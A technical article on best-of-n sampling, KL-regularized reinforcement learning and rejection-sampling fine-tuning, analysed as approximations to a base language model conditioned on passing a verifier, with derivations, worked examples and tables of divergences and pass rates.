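# Best-of-n sampling and rejection-sampling fine-tuning as approximations to a language model conditioned on success

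## The base model conditioned on success, and how to measure distance from it

A language model assigns a probability to every text that could follow a prompt, and sampling from the model means drawing one text according to those probabilities. For some tasks, a program can check the output, for instance by running generated code against unit tests or passing a formal proof to a proof assistant such as Lean. Best-of-n sampling uses these checks when the model is run, by drawing several outputs and returning one that passes. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses them in training, by training the model to imitate its passing outputs. Reinforcement learning (RL) also uses them in training, but turns them into a reward and raises or lowers the probability of the model's own samples accordingly.

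These methods approximate the original model conditioned on success, which is the distribution we get by discarding every output that fails the check and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one. This distribution is simple to define, but sampling from it takes a lot of compute when the task is hard, which is why approximations that need less compute are of interest. Judging them requires an exact definition of the conditioned model and a measure of distance from it.

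### Base policy, verifier and pass rate

A policy, in the vocabulary of RL, is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here an action is a complete output y, and the base policy, base(y|x), is the probability that the model gives to y on prompt x before the training under discussion. The verifier v(y) equals 1 if it accepts the output and 0 if it rejects it. The pass rate Z(x) is the probability that a single sample from the base policy passes:

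Z(x) = Σ base(y|x) v(y), summed over all outputs y.

Pass rates vary widely between prompts, even within one benchmark. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and a set of 164 hand-written programming problems. The paper prints three of the problems as examples, and Codex's single-sample pass rates on them were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

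If the samples are independent, the probability that at least one of k passes, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − Z)^k. For the hardest of the three problems, it is about 39% at k = 100, compared with 0.5% for a single sample. Over the whole benchmark, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k can also be read as the score of a best-of-k procedure in which an oracle with access to the unit tests picks the sample.

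Putting an estimate of the pass rate Z into the formula for pass@k gives an answer that is too low on average, because (1 − Z)^k is a convex function of Z. Chen and colleagues instead draw n ≥ k samples, count the number c that pass, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n include a correct one, and it is an unbiased estimate of pass@k.

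### The success-conditioned policy

For any prompt with Z(x) > 0, the success-conditioned policy is

p*(y|x) = base(y|x) v(y) / Z(x).

Conditioning on success gives rejected outputs probability zero and multiplies the probability of each accepted output by 1/Z, so accepted outputs keep their relative probabilities. Any output with zero probability under the base policy also has zero probability under p*.

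Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this distribution the filtered model and illustrates it with a small example. Five possible outputs have base probabilities (0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25), and the verifier accepts the first three. The pass rate is therefore 0.5, and dividing the accepted outputs' probabilities by it gives p* = (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0). The second output is 2.2 times as likely as the first both before and after filtering.

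Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so p* can also be expressed as a distribution over the next token. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) defines the success-conditioned policy this way, as the distribution of the next token given the text so far and given that the finished output succeeds. Let V(s) be the probability that the base policy, continuing from partial text s, ends with an accepted output. By Bayes' rule, the success-conditioned probability of each next token is its base probability times V(text with the token added) / V(text so far). When these probabilities are multiplied over a complete output, the intermediate V's cancel, leaving base(y|x) v(y)/Z(x), the same p* as before. To match p* exactly, a network's next-token probabilities would have to reflect how each possible token changes the chance of eventual success.

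Conditioning on success improves a policy less when luck affects the outcome. Russo gives the example of two slot-machine arms that pay out with probability 0.495 and 0.505. A policy that picks each half the time wins 50% of its plays, and imitating its winning plays raises this only to 50.005%. When a verifier always gives the same verdict on the same text, luck has no effect, so exact conditioning raises the success rate from Z to 1 in one step and a second round changes nothing. Repetition does help with graded rewards or random environments. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, proved for a broad class of decision problems that repeated updates converge to the best policy that uses only actions the initial policy could already take.

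### Why this distribution and not another

Many distributions pass the verifier every time. One could put all the probability on a single correct answer, or spread it evenly over all of them. What distinguishes p* is that it departs least from the base policy, where the measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q,

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y)/Q(y)],

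with natural logarithms throughout. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if P gives any probability to an output that Q rules out. It is also asymmetric, since the average runs over samples from P, and the two directions can disagree badly.

Now let q be any distribution that produces only accepted outputs. On those outputs base(y|x) = Z(x) p*(y|x), and substituting this into the definition gives

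KL(q, base) = KL(q, p*) + log(1/Z).

The last term is the same for every q, so the sum is smallest when KL(q, p*) = 0, that is, when q is p*. The minimum KL divergence from the base model at perfect accuracy is therefore log(1/Z). In the five-output example this is log 2, or 0.69. Putting all the probability on the first output also gives perfect accuracy, but the divergence is then log 10, or 2.30. For a problem with a pass rate of 0.005, the minimum is 5.3.

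Russo proved a related result using a different measure, the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative change in probability. He showed that success conditioning achieves the largest first-order gain in success rate within a certain chi-squared distance of the starting policy, and that the data determine this distance, rather than a setting chosen by the developer. If a complete output is treated as one action, the relative gain and the distance both equal (1 − Z)/Z. By either measure, p* is far from the base policy on hard prompts.

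### The limit of KL-regularized reinforcement learning

The same distribution emerges from RL. The plain objective is the expected reward, which with a pass/fail verifier is just the probability of acceptance. It cannot tell p* apart from a policy that repeats one correct answer, because both score 1. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy, and maximize

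J(π) = E[v(y)] − β KL(π, base),

where π is the policy in training, E is the average over its samples, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy under this objective multiplies the base probabilities by an exponential of the reward:

p_β(y|x) = base(y|x) exp(v(y)/β) / Z_β(x),

with Z_β(x) the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof takes one line. Writing out KL(π, p_β) and rearranging gives J(π) = β log Z_β − β KL(π, p_β). Only the second term depends on π, and it is largest, at zero, when π equals p_β.

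Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the base policy in this formula as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence, and the optimum as the posterior. Much later work adopts this interpretation. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof and notes that it is mathematically the same as the one behind variational inference, the standard technique for approximating a posterior by optimization.

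With a binary reward, p_β is the base model conditioned on a report of success from an imperfect checker. Subtracting 1 from every reward leaves p_β unchanged and makes the evidence factor 1 for an accepted output and exp(−1/β) for a rejected one. These factors are the probabilities that the checker passes a good output and a bad one. At β = 1 it passes 37% of bad outputs, and at β = 0.2 fewer than 1%. As β goes to 0, the probability of passing a bad output goes to 0 and p_β approaches p*.

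The algebra confirms this. For an accepted output,

p_β(y|x) = base(y|x) / [Z + (1 − Z) exp(−1/β)],

which tends to base(y|x)/Z, while the probability of every rejected output tends to zero. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, had proved convergence in this sense. Dymetman added that KL(p*, p_β) also goes to zero, and set beside it the fact that KL(p_β, p*) is infinite for every positive β. However small β becomes, p_β still gives some probability to rejected outputs, and p* gives them none. In the five-output example the accepted share under p_β is 88% at β = 0.5 and 99.3% at β = 0.2.

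How small β must be depends on the prompt. Dymetman's formula for the β that produces an accepted share μ is

β = 1 / [log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − Z)/Z)].

A base policy with Z = 0.1 needs a β of about 0.23 to reach 90% acceptance, and one with Z = 0.5 needs about 0.45. Dymetman points out that this makes a fixed β hard to interpret across models of different strength. It is also hard to interpret across prompts given to one model. At β = 0.2, acceptance is almost 100% on a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 but only 43% on a prompt with a pass rate of 0.005. A training run with a single β can therefore have an optimum close to p* on easy prompts and far from it on hard ones.

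### PPO and GRPO

These formulas describe the optimum but not how to reach it. Policy-gradient RL tries to reach it by sampling from the current network, scoring the samples, and adjusting the weights so that samples with above-average scores become more likely and the rest less likely. The difference between a sample's score and the average is its advantage. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) usually estimates the average with a second network, the critic. PPO also limits each step. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a small fraction from its value when the sample was drawn, moving it further in that direction no longer improves the objective.

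Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the critic. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes GRPO as sampling a group of outputs for each prompt and computing the baseline from their scores, while keeping PPO's limit on step size and a KL penalty. The usual advantage is the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two outputs in a group of eight pass, each gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58. Every token in an output gets the same advantage, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). If all the outputs in a group pass or all fail, their rewards are equal, so the group contributes no gradient apart from the penalty term, as He, Fried and Welleck (2025) note in *Rewarding the Unlikely*.

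Kruszewski and colleagues observe that some developers drop the penalty by setting β to zero. All policies whose outputs are always accepted then score equally on the objective, so the details of the optimization determine which one the network approaches.

### Why the distance matters

Arguments about what RL does to a language model often assume that the result is p* or close to it. For example, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which analyzes the risks of steering pretrained models, treats RL with a KL penalty as approaching a Bayesian update of the pretrained model. If that were exact, one could predict a good deal about a trained model without training it. The model would find no answer that the base policy could not already produce, it would keep the base policy's relative probabilities among correct answers, and habits that the reward doesn't score would change only as far as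 they correlate with success. These predictions become less reliable as the trained policy moves away from p*. The paper also concedes that explicit KL penalties often make little practical difference compared with stopping training early, which gives reason to doubt that a real run ends at the optimum of its stated objective. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing the wrong target distribution and failing to reach it in training. Distance from p* measures the second failure.

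### Leakage and shape divergence

A trained policy π can differ from p* by still producing rejected outputs, or by favouring different accepted ones. The forward KL divergence, KL(p*, π), separates the two cleanly. Write π(accepted) for the total probability that π gives to accepted outputs, and π_A for π restricted to those outputs and rescaled. On accepted outputs π(y) = π(accepted) π_A(y), and therefore

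KL(p*, π) = Σ p*(y) log [p*(y) / (π(accepted) π_A(y))]
= −log π(accepted) + KL(p*, π_A).

The first term depends only on leakage, the probability that π gives to rejected outputs. The second, the shape divergence, is zero exactly when π keeps the base policy's relative probabilities among accepted outputs. Kruszewski and colleagues proved a more general version of this split for a family of divergences ranging from forward KL to reverse KL, KL(π, p*). As the divergence approaches reverse KL, the leakage term grows without bound while the shape term stays finite, so comparisons between policies come to depend almost entirely on accuracy.

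Dymetman's example includes three policies to set against p*. One is p* with 7% of its probability spilled onto the rejected outputs. Another, (0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01), is nearly always right but heavily favours the third output. The last always returns the first output. Applying the split to them, and to the base policy and the RL optimum at β = 0.2, gives:

| Policy | Accepted share | Leakage term | Shape divergence | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
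|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | infinite |
| RL optimum, β = 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0 | 0.007 | infinite |
| Spilled | 0.93 | 0.073 | 0 | 0.073 | infinite |
| Lopsided | 0.98 | 0.020 | 0.892 | 0.912 | infinite |
| Single answer | 1.00 | 0 | infinite | infinite | 1.609 |

The reverse direction is of little use here because it is infinite for any policy that gives incorrect outputs any probability, and networks normally give every output some. Only the single-answer policy is at a finite distance, even though it has lost two of the three correct outputs. In the forward direction, the untrained base policy, which is wrong half the time, is closer to p* than the lopsided policy, which is right 98% of the time. Anyone who cares mainly about accuracy would rank these two the other way, which is a good reason to report the two terms separately.

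The zero in the second row holds for every β. With the KL penalty, the optimal policy p_β gives some probability to rejected outputs but keeps the proportions among accepted ones unchanged, so the whole distance between p_β and p* is leakage. If a network trained on this objective shows shape divergence, the cause has to lie in how training fell short of that optimum. The objective does little to discourage this shortfall when β is small. Once β drops below about 0.064, J is higher for the lopsided policy than for the spilled one, because the lopsided policy's five extra points of accuracy outweigh its larger KL penalty.

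Pass@k, the measure that most experiments report, captures only part of this distance. On a single prompt it equals 1 − leakage^k, which does not depend on shape divergence, so the single-answer policy has a perfect pass@k. Averaged over a benchmark, pass@k falls below the base policy's value when leakage has risen on some prompts. If training moves a model's pass rates on two prompts from 0.5 and 0.01 to 1 and 0, average pass@1 rises from about 26% to 50%, while average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%. The model has moved away from p* on the second prompt, since p* always passes on prompts where the base policy has any chance of passing.

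Shape divergence takes more work to measure than leakage, which requires only samples from the trained policy and a verifier. To estimate the total distance, one can draw accepted samples from the base policy, average log base(y|x) − log π(y|x) over them, and add log(1/Z). Subtracting the leakage term leaves the shape divergence. Each accepted sample takes 1/Z draws on average, so the procedure is slow when Z is small. It also compares exact strings, so two proofs that differ only in a variable name count as different outputs. A large shape divergence may therefore reflect a change of style as easily as the loss of a method of solution.

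## Best-of-n sampling with a verifier

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs independently from the base policy and returns one that the verifier accepts, or one of the rejected outputs if none passes. It stays closer to the definition of p* than any method that involves training, because it keeps the network's weights fixed and changes only which outputs the user sees.

### The output distribution

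Suppose the procedure goes through the samples in order and returns the first that passes. It returns a particular accepted output y at position i if the first i − 1 samples all fail, which has probability (1 − Z)^(i−1), and the next sample is y, which has probability base(y|x). Adding up the positions gives

P(return y) = base(y|x) [1 + (1 − Z) + … + (1 − Z)^(n−1)] = base(y|x) [1 − (1 − Z)^n] / Z.

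The probability that at least one of the n samples passes, pass@n, is q = 1 − (1 − Z)^n. The right-hand side is therefore q p*(y|x). Dividing by q gives the distribution of the output when at least one sample passes, which is exactly p* for every n.

Picking at random among the accepted samples gives the same result, as does any other rule that ignores their content. Given the verdicts, the accepted samples are independent draws from p*, so one chosen by position or at random is also a draw from p*. Choosing by content changes the distribution. In Dymetman's five-output example, where p* = (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0), best-of-8 returns the first output about 20% of the time. If the procedure chose that output whenever it appeared, perhaps because it was the shortest, the share would be 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%, and would approach 100% as n grew.

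When all n samples fail, the same reasoning shows that the returned output is a draw from the base policy restricted to rejected outputs. Call this distribution rej. Best-of-n is therefore a mixture:

best-of-n(y|x) = q p*(y|x) + (1 − q) rej(y|x).

The two parts have no outputs in common, so the total variation distance between best-of-n and p* (the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of outputs) is exactly (1 − Z)^n. The leakage is also (1 − Z)^n. The shape divergence is zero, so the forward KL divergence from p* is −log q.

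How close best-of-n comes to p* depends heavily on the prompt. With eight samples, q is 83% at a pass rate of 0.2 but only 8% at a pass rate of 0.01, where best-of-8 still mostly returns ordinary failed outputs from the base policy.

### The equivalent KL penalty

The optimum of KL-regularized RL, p_β, likewise changes only the total probability of accepted and of rejected outputs. Best-of-n must therefore equal p_β for whichever β produces an accepted share of q, and Dymetman's formula for β gives

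1/β = log[q/(1 − q)] − log[Z/(1 − Z)].

For best-of-8, β is about 0.33 on the prompt with Z = 0.2 and about 0.47 on the prompt with Z = 0.01.

The formula is easier to interpret in terms of odds. p_β multiplies the odds of acceptance by exp(1/β), and for best-of-n this factor is 1 + 1/(1 − Z) + … + 1/(1 − Z)^(n−1). On very hard prompts every term is close to 1, so the factor is close to n and β is close to 1/log n. On easier prompts the factor is larger. With eight samples, it is 8.3 at Z = 0.01 and 19.8 at Z = 0.2.

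The optimal policy for RL with a fixed β multiplies the odds of passing by the same factor on every prompt. With β = 0.48, that factor is 8, and the optimal policy passes 7.5% of the time on the hard prompt, almost the same as best-of-8. On the easier prompt it passes 67% of the time, compared with 83% for best-of-8. A fixed n therefore amounts to a weaker KL penalty on prompts that the base policy handles fairly well.

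The equivalence also means that no policy at the same KL divergence from the base policy has a higher acceptance probability than best-of-n, because p_β is the optimum of the KL-regularized objective. With graded rewards this is only approximately true. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) measures success by win rate, the probability that an output scores at least as well as one from the base policy. It finds that the best possible policy's win rate is less than one percentage point higher than best-of-n's at equal KL divergence.

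*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) gives another way to write best-of-n as a KL-regularized optimum, which also covers graded rewards. It uses β = 1/(n − 1) on every prompt and replaces the reward with the logarithm of the fraction of base outputs that score no higher, plus a correction for ties. With a pass/fail verifier, that fraction is 1 for accepted outputs and 1 − Z for rejected ones, so the reward now depends on the prompt and the penalty coefficient does not.

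### How far best-of-n moves from the base policy

The mixture formula gives the KL divergence from the base policy directly:

KL(best-of-n, base) = q log(q/Z) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − Z)].

At n = 8, the KL divergence is 0.92 nats (units based on natural logarithms) for Z = 0.2 and 0.09 nats for Z = 0.01. Many papers use a simpler formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.20 nats at n = 8 for every prompt.

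The simpler formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, is exact when scores vary continuously and no two outputs tie. Let u be the fraction of base outputs that score below a given output y. For a random base sample, u is uniform between 0 and 1, and best-of-n multiplies the base probability of y by n u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of log n + (n − 1) log u over the outputs that best-of-n returns. Each returned output has the largest u of n samples, so the average of log u is −1/n, which gives the formula.

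Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that for a model with finitely many possible outputs, the formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence. In their counterexample, which has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad, the divergence never exceeds log 2, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. Their general proof assumes that no two outputs have the same reward. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extended the bound to tied rewards, which covers pass/fail verifiers.

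To see why ties lower the divergence, suppose we attach a random number to every sample and rank accepted samples above rejected ones, then by their numbers. No two pairs of output and number tie, so best-of-n applied to the pairs has a KL divergence of exactly log n − (n − 1)/n from the base distribution over pairs. Dropping the numbers leaves the mixture described above, and discarding information can never increase a KL divergence.

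Gui and colleagues defend the formula as a good approximation, on the grounds that any single response is very unlikely. That is reasonable for a reward model that gives different texts different scores, but a pass/fail verifier gives all accepted outputs the same score however many there are. What matters then is the size of nZ. Once n is well above 1/Z, the true divergence levels off at log(1/Z), the divergence of p* itself:

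| Pass rate Z | n | q | Equivalent β | KL from base (nats) | log n − (n − 1)/n | Forward KL from p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 1.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.61 | 3.62 | below 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 8 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 2.56 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 2.27 | 3.62 | 0.46 |

The error matters when researchers compare best-of-n with RL by plotting reward against KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues point out that plots using the formula make best-of-n look worse than it is, because the formula overstates its divergence from the base model.

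Mroueh also bounds the total variation distance from the base policy, which for a pass/fail verifier equals the gain in acceptance, q − Z. For n = 8 the bound is 0.65, so eight samples can raise acceptance on a prompt by at most 65 percentage points. The gain reaches this maximum only when the pass rate is about 26%.

### The cost of an accepted output

Drawing until an output passes removes the leakage entirely. Beirami and colleagues call this rewind-and-repeat and show that it samples from p* exactly, taking 1/Z draws on average, or 5 draws at Z = 0.2 and 100 at Z = 0.01. The number of draws also gives an estimate of log(1/Z), which is needed to estimate a trained policy's total distance from p*. If the first success comes at draw M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), taken as zero when M = 1, is an unbiased estimate of log(1/Z).

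Best-of-n that stops at its first success uses q/Z draws on average, so it also uses 1/Z draws per accepted output. Drawing all eight samples in parallel takes less time but wastes some of them, using 9.6 draws per accepted output on the easier prompt and about 104 on the harder one. A 99% chance of at least one success requires an n of at least 21 on the easier prompt and 459 on the harder one.

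Checking partial outputs can reduce computation, but it can also change the distribution. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) considers a model that writes D random binary tokens when only one string is acceptable. Rejecting complete strings takes 2^D attempts on average. With a verifier that can tell whether a partial string still has an acceptable completion, rejecting one token at a time takes only 2D calls on average. When several strings are acceptable, the token-by-token method may not sample from p*. Suppose that the four two-token strings are equally likely and that 00, 10 and 11 are acceptable. Then p* gives each of these three a probability of 1/3. The token-by-token method accepts either first token, even though 1 is twice as likely as 0 to lead to an acceptable string, so it produces 00 half the time and 10 and 11 a quarter of the time each.

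### Wrong verdicts and graded scores

So far, success has meant passing the verifier. If the verifier accepts some incorrect outputs, best-of-n still converges to p*, but p* includes those outputs. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of returning a correct output when the procedure picks at random among accepted samples. It is the probability that at least one sample passes, times the verifier's precision, the fraction of accepted outputs that are correct. More samples raise only the first factor. With a verifier that accepts every correct output and 5% of incorrect ones, the chance of returning a correct output can't rise above 83% if the base policy is correct 20% of the time, or above 17% if it is correct 1% of the time. False acceptances therefore limit accuracy most on hard prompts, where large n would otherwise be most useful.

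Using several judges does not reliably prevent errors, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In one of Iyengar's datasets, a third of the wrong answers to mathematics problems were marked correct by at least six of eight language-model judges.

Sriraman and Block (2026) note in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that most real tasks have no ground-truth check. Developers then usually train a reward model to score outputs, and best-of-n returns the one with the highest score. This breaks the equivalence with p* even if the reward model ranks every correct output above every incorrect one, because best-of-n now also chooses among correct outputs by score. As n grows, leakage disappears, but shape divergence grows because best-of-n concentrates on the highest-scoring correct outputs.

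An imperfect reward model can also make accuracy fall as n rises. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct sample and the highest-scoring incorrect one. If correct outputs have a higher average score but incorrect ones have more variable scores, the average decides the contest at small n and the extremes decide it at large n. For normally distributed scores, they estimate that the incorrect side catches up at about

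n = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

If the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, this point is at about 7 samples when the means differ by 1 and about 3,000 when they differ by 2. The safe range of n therefore depends heavily on the quality of the reward model. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. They found that correct responses had the higher mean score, but incorrect ones often had the larger variance. With some reward models, accuracy rose and then fell as n increased.

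Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n with an imperfect reward model can get worse once n passes a threshold, and they observed this on grade-school mathematics problems. A pass/fail verifier can't cause this decline, because the procedure doesn't search for the output that the verifier overrates most. The verifier's mistakes still limit the success rate, no matter how large n is.

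### Voting and temperature

Majority voting, which returns the most common final answer among the samples, needs no verifier. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that as the number of samples grows, the vote converges to the base policy's most likely answer, whether right or wrong. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.1 and a wrong answer has a probability of 0.2, best-of-n with a verifier eventually succeeds, but majority voting converges to a wrong answer.

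Voting can fail on many problems for which at least one sample is correct. According to Iyengar, voting over samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, stays near 43% accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems, although with enough samples at least one is correct on 98% of the problems. The gap was smaller in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), which used 16 samples per question from three models. Voting was right in 78.4% of cases, and the samples included a correct answer in 87.7%.

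Voting can also fail when a question has several valid answers, because they split the vote. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four valid answers, each with probability 0.15, and one invalid answer with probability 0.4. With enough samples, the invalid answer always wins the vote, whereas a perfect verifier finds a valid answer among eight samples 99.9% of the time. The paper also tests causal-reasoning questions with more than one valid answer. Among 576 sets of samples that contained a valid answer, an invalid answer won the vote outright in 226. A symbolic checker picked a valid answer in 69% of those 226.

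Changing the sampling temperature changes the base policy but not the verifier. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) defines sampling at temperature T as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Best-of-n then approximates this altered distribution conditioned on success. In the five-output example, a temperature of 0.5 makes the second output 4.8 times as likely as the first, up from 2.2 times, and drawing more samples does not restore the original ratio. The lower temperature also reduces the pass rate from 50% to 42%, because the two most likely outputs happen to be wrong. Language models usually apply temperature to each token separately, which changes the probabilities of complete outputs in a less regular way. Experiments often use a temperature other than 1 (Vaidya and colleagues mostly used 0.8), so their best-of-n results are for a base policy somewhat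 different from the model's own distribution.

### Removing the verifier from run time

Even with a reliable verifier and a temperature of 1, best-of-n needs the verifier and up to n samples every time someone uses the model. A programmer who asks for a new function may have no tests for it yet, in which case best-of-n can't select a sample. Developers can instead do the sampling and verification during training, where they can choose prompts that come with a check. The simplest version trains the network to imitate its accepted samples. BOND (Sessa et al.) trains a network to match the best-of-n distribution by minimizing a weighted sum of the forward and reverse KL divergences. BoNBoN (Gui et al.) trains it on both the best and the worst of each set of n samples.

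## One round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning

A single round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) has four steps:

1. Collect prompts whose outputs a program can check.
2. Draw n outputs for each prompt from the base policy.
3. Discard every output that the verifier rejects.
4. Fine-tune a network to imitate the outputs that remain.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) named rejection-sampling fine-tuning in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* and applied it to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on human-written solutions to the 7,473 training questions, then drew 100 solutions per question from each fine-tuned model at temperature 0.7. They discarded solutions with a wrong answer or faulty arithmetic and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. They then added the human solutions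 and trained the original pretrained model on the combined set for three epochs (passes through the data).

In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) used a recipe closer to the four steps. He trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on synthetic counting problems with integer answers. For each prompt, he drew 192 samples at temperature 1 and kept every correct one except exact duplicates.

### Why the target is p*

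Step 4 uses the ordinary training loss of a language model, the average of −log π(y|x) over the training outputs. An accepted sample from the base policy is an exact draw from p*. With unlimited samples, the average loss on one prompt is therefore

−Σ p*(y|x) log π(y|x) = H(p*) + KL(p*, π),

where H(p*) is the entropy of p*, which does not depend on π. Minimizing the loss is the same as minimizing the forward KL divergence, which is zero only when π equals p*. With unlimited data and a network able to represent p*, one round of RFT would produce p* exactly.

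Kruszewski and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the gradient. They show that the direction that reduces the forward KL fastest is

(1/Z) E[v(y) ∇ log π(y|x)], averaging over samples y from the base policy.

Without the factor 1/Z, this is the expected RFT update.

The argument holds only if the loss covers the whole output, including its end marker. Chaudhry's first recipe left this marker out of the loss, and the share of outputs that reached the length limit on validation problems rose to 36%. With the marker included, the share on test problems was between 1.7% and 3.3%, below the base model's 4.3%. Chaudhry's verifier also rejects any output that reaches the limit, so in his experiment p* is the base policy conditioned on answering correctly within the limit.

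### Easy prompts dominate the loss

On a single prompt, the missing factor 1/Z makes no difference to where the minimum lies. Across many prompts, it changes how much each one counts. If every prompt gets n samples and all accepted outputs stay in the training set, the expected total loss is

n Σ Z(x) [H(p*) + KL(p*, π)], summed over prompts x,

so each prompt has a weight proportional to its pass rate. With 100 samples each, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.9 supplies about 90 examples and a prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 supplies about 5.

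A network that could fit every prompt separately would still reach p* on both. Real networks have limited capacity and training time, and most of their updates come from prompts that the base policy could already handle. The problem may not be visible in the training loss. Suppose training fits the easier prompt perfectly and leaves the harder one unchanged. On the harder prompt, the forward KL is still log 20, or 3.0 nats, and 95% of outputs are still wrong. But only 5 of the 95 training examples come from that prompt, so the average loss is only 0.16 nats above its minimum.

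The effect was strong in Chaudhry's data. He called a prompt hard if at most one of eight initial samples was correct, and 34 of the 100 prompts in his mixed training set were hard. They supplied only 595 of the 7,961 training examples, an average of 17.5 each, compared with about 112 for each of the other prompts.

One remedy is to keep at most a fixed number of accepted outputs per prompt, chosen at random. Another is to divide each example's loss by the number of accepted outputs for its prompt. Both leave p* as the target, because randomly chosen accepted outputs are still draws from p*. Chaudhry suggests that a cap might make RFT more competitive with RL, but did not test one.

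Neither remedy helps when a prompt has no accepted output at all, which happens with probability (1 − Z)^n:

| Pass rate Z | Examples from 100 samples, all kept | Chance of no example from 100 samples | Examples from 8 samples, at most one kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 | almost 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.6% | 0.34 |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 61% | 0.04 |

The example counts are averages. The last column shows that a cap evens out the weights only with enough samples to find a success on the hard prompts.

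In Chaudhry's mixed set, 5 of the 100 prompts had no correct output among 192 samples. Drawing fewer samples leaves far more prompts without one. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) describes training language models to reorder lists of items represented only by codes. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, its RFT baseline drew eight samples for each of 6,000 prompts and kept the first accepted one, yielding 1,940 examples. The other two-thirds of the prompts contributed nothing, and no checkpoint outperformed the starting model on development data. When a prompt has no accepted output, any change in the model's behaviour on it comes from training on other prompts.

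### Small samples and memorization

With a finite training set, the loss is lowest when the network reproduces the accepted samples in the same proportions as the training set. Kruszewski and colleagues note that RFT can overfit for this reason. In Dymetman's five-output example, where p* = (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0), a set of three accepted samples has a 51% chance of missing the first output. A network that memorized such a set would produce only correct outputs on this prompt, but its forward KL from p* would be infinite because it could no longer produce the first output, which is also correct.

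When outputs are hundreds of tokens long, almost every sample is unique and even a large training set contains only a tiny part of p*, so RFT relies on the network to generalize from the samples to similar outputs. With too little training, the network stays close to its starting point. If it started from the base policy, nearly all of its distance from p* is then leakage. Training too much reduces leakage but adds shape divergence.

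Developers usually choose the amount of training by accuracy on held-out problems. Chaudhry compared 2, 4 and 8 epochs at three learning rates this way. This method guards against a loss of accuracy on new problems but can't detect shape divergence, which can only be measured with fresh accepted samples from the base policy.

The model that supplies the samples may also have memorized the training questions. Yuan and colleagues sampled from models that had already trained for three epochs on human solutions to the same questions. Their 33-billion-parameter model averaged 88.7 correct solutions per 100 samples on those questions, but its accuracy on test questions was 54.6%. Its correct solutions averaged 2.78 distinct lists of equations per question, compared with 5.25 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, and RFT did not improve the larger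 model. Even exact conditioning would have given it little variety to learn from, because its p* on the training questions was already narrow.

### Edits that change the target

Most recipes edit the accepted samples before training, and some edits mean that even unlimited data would no longer lead to p*.

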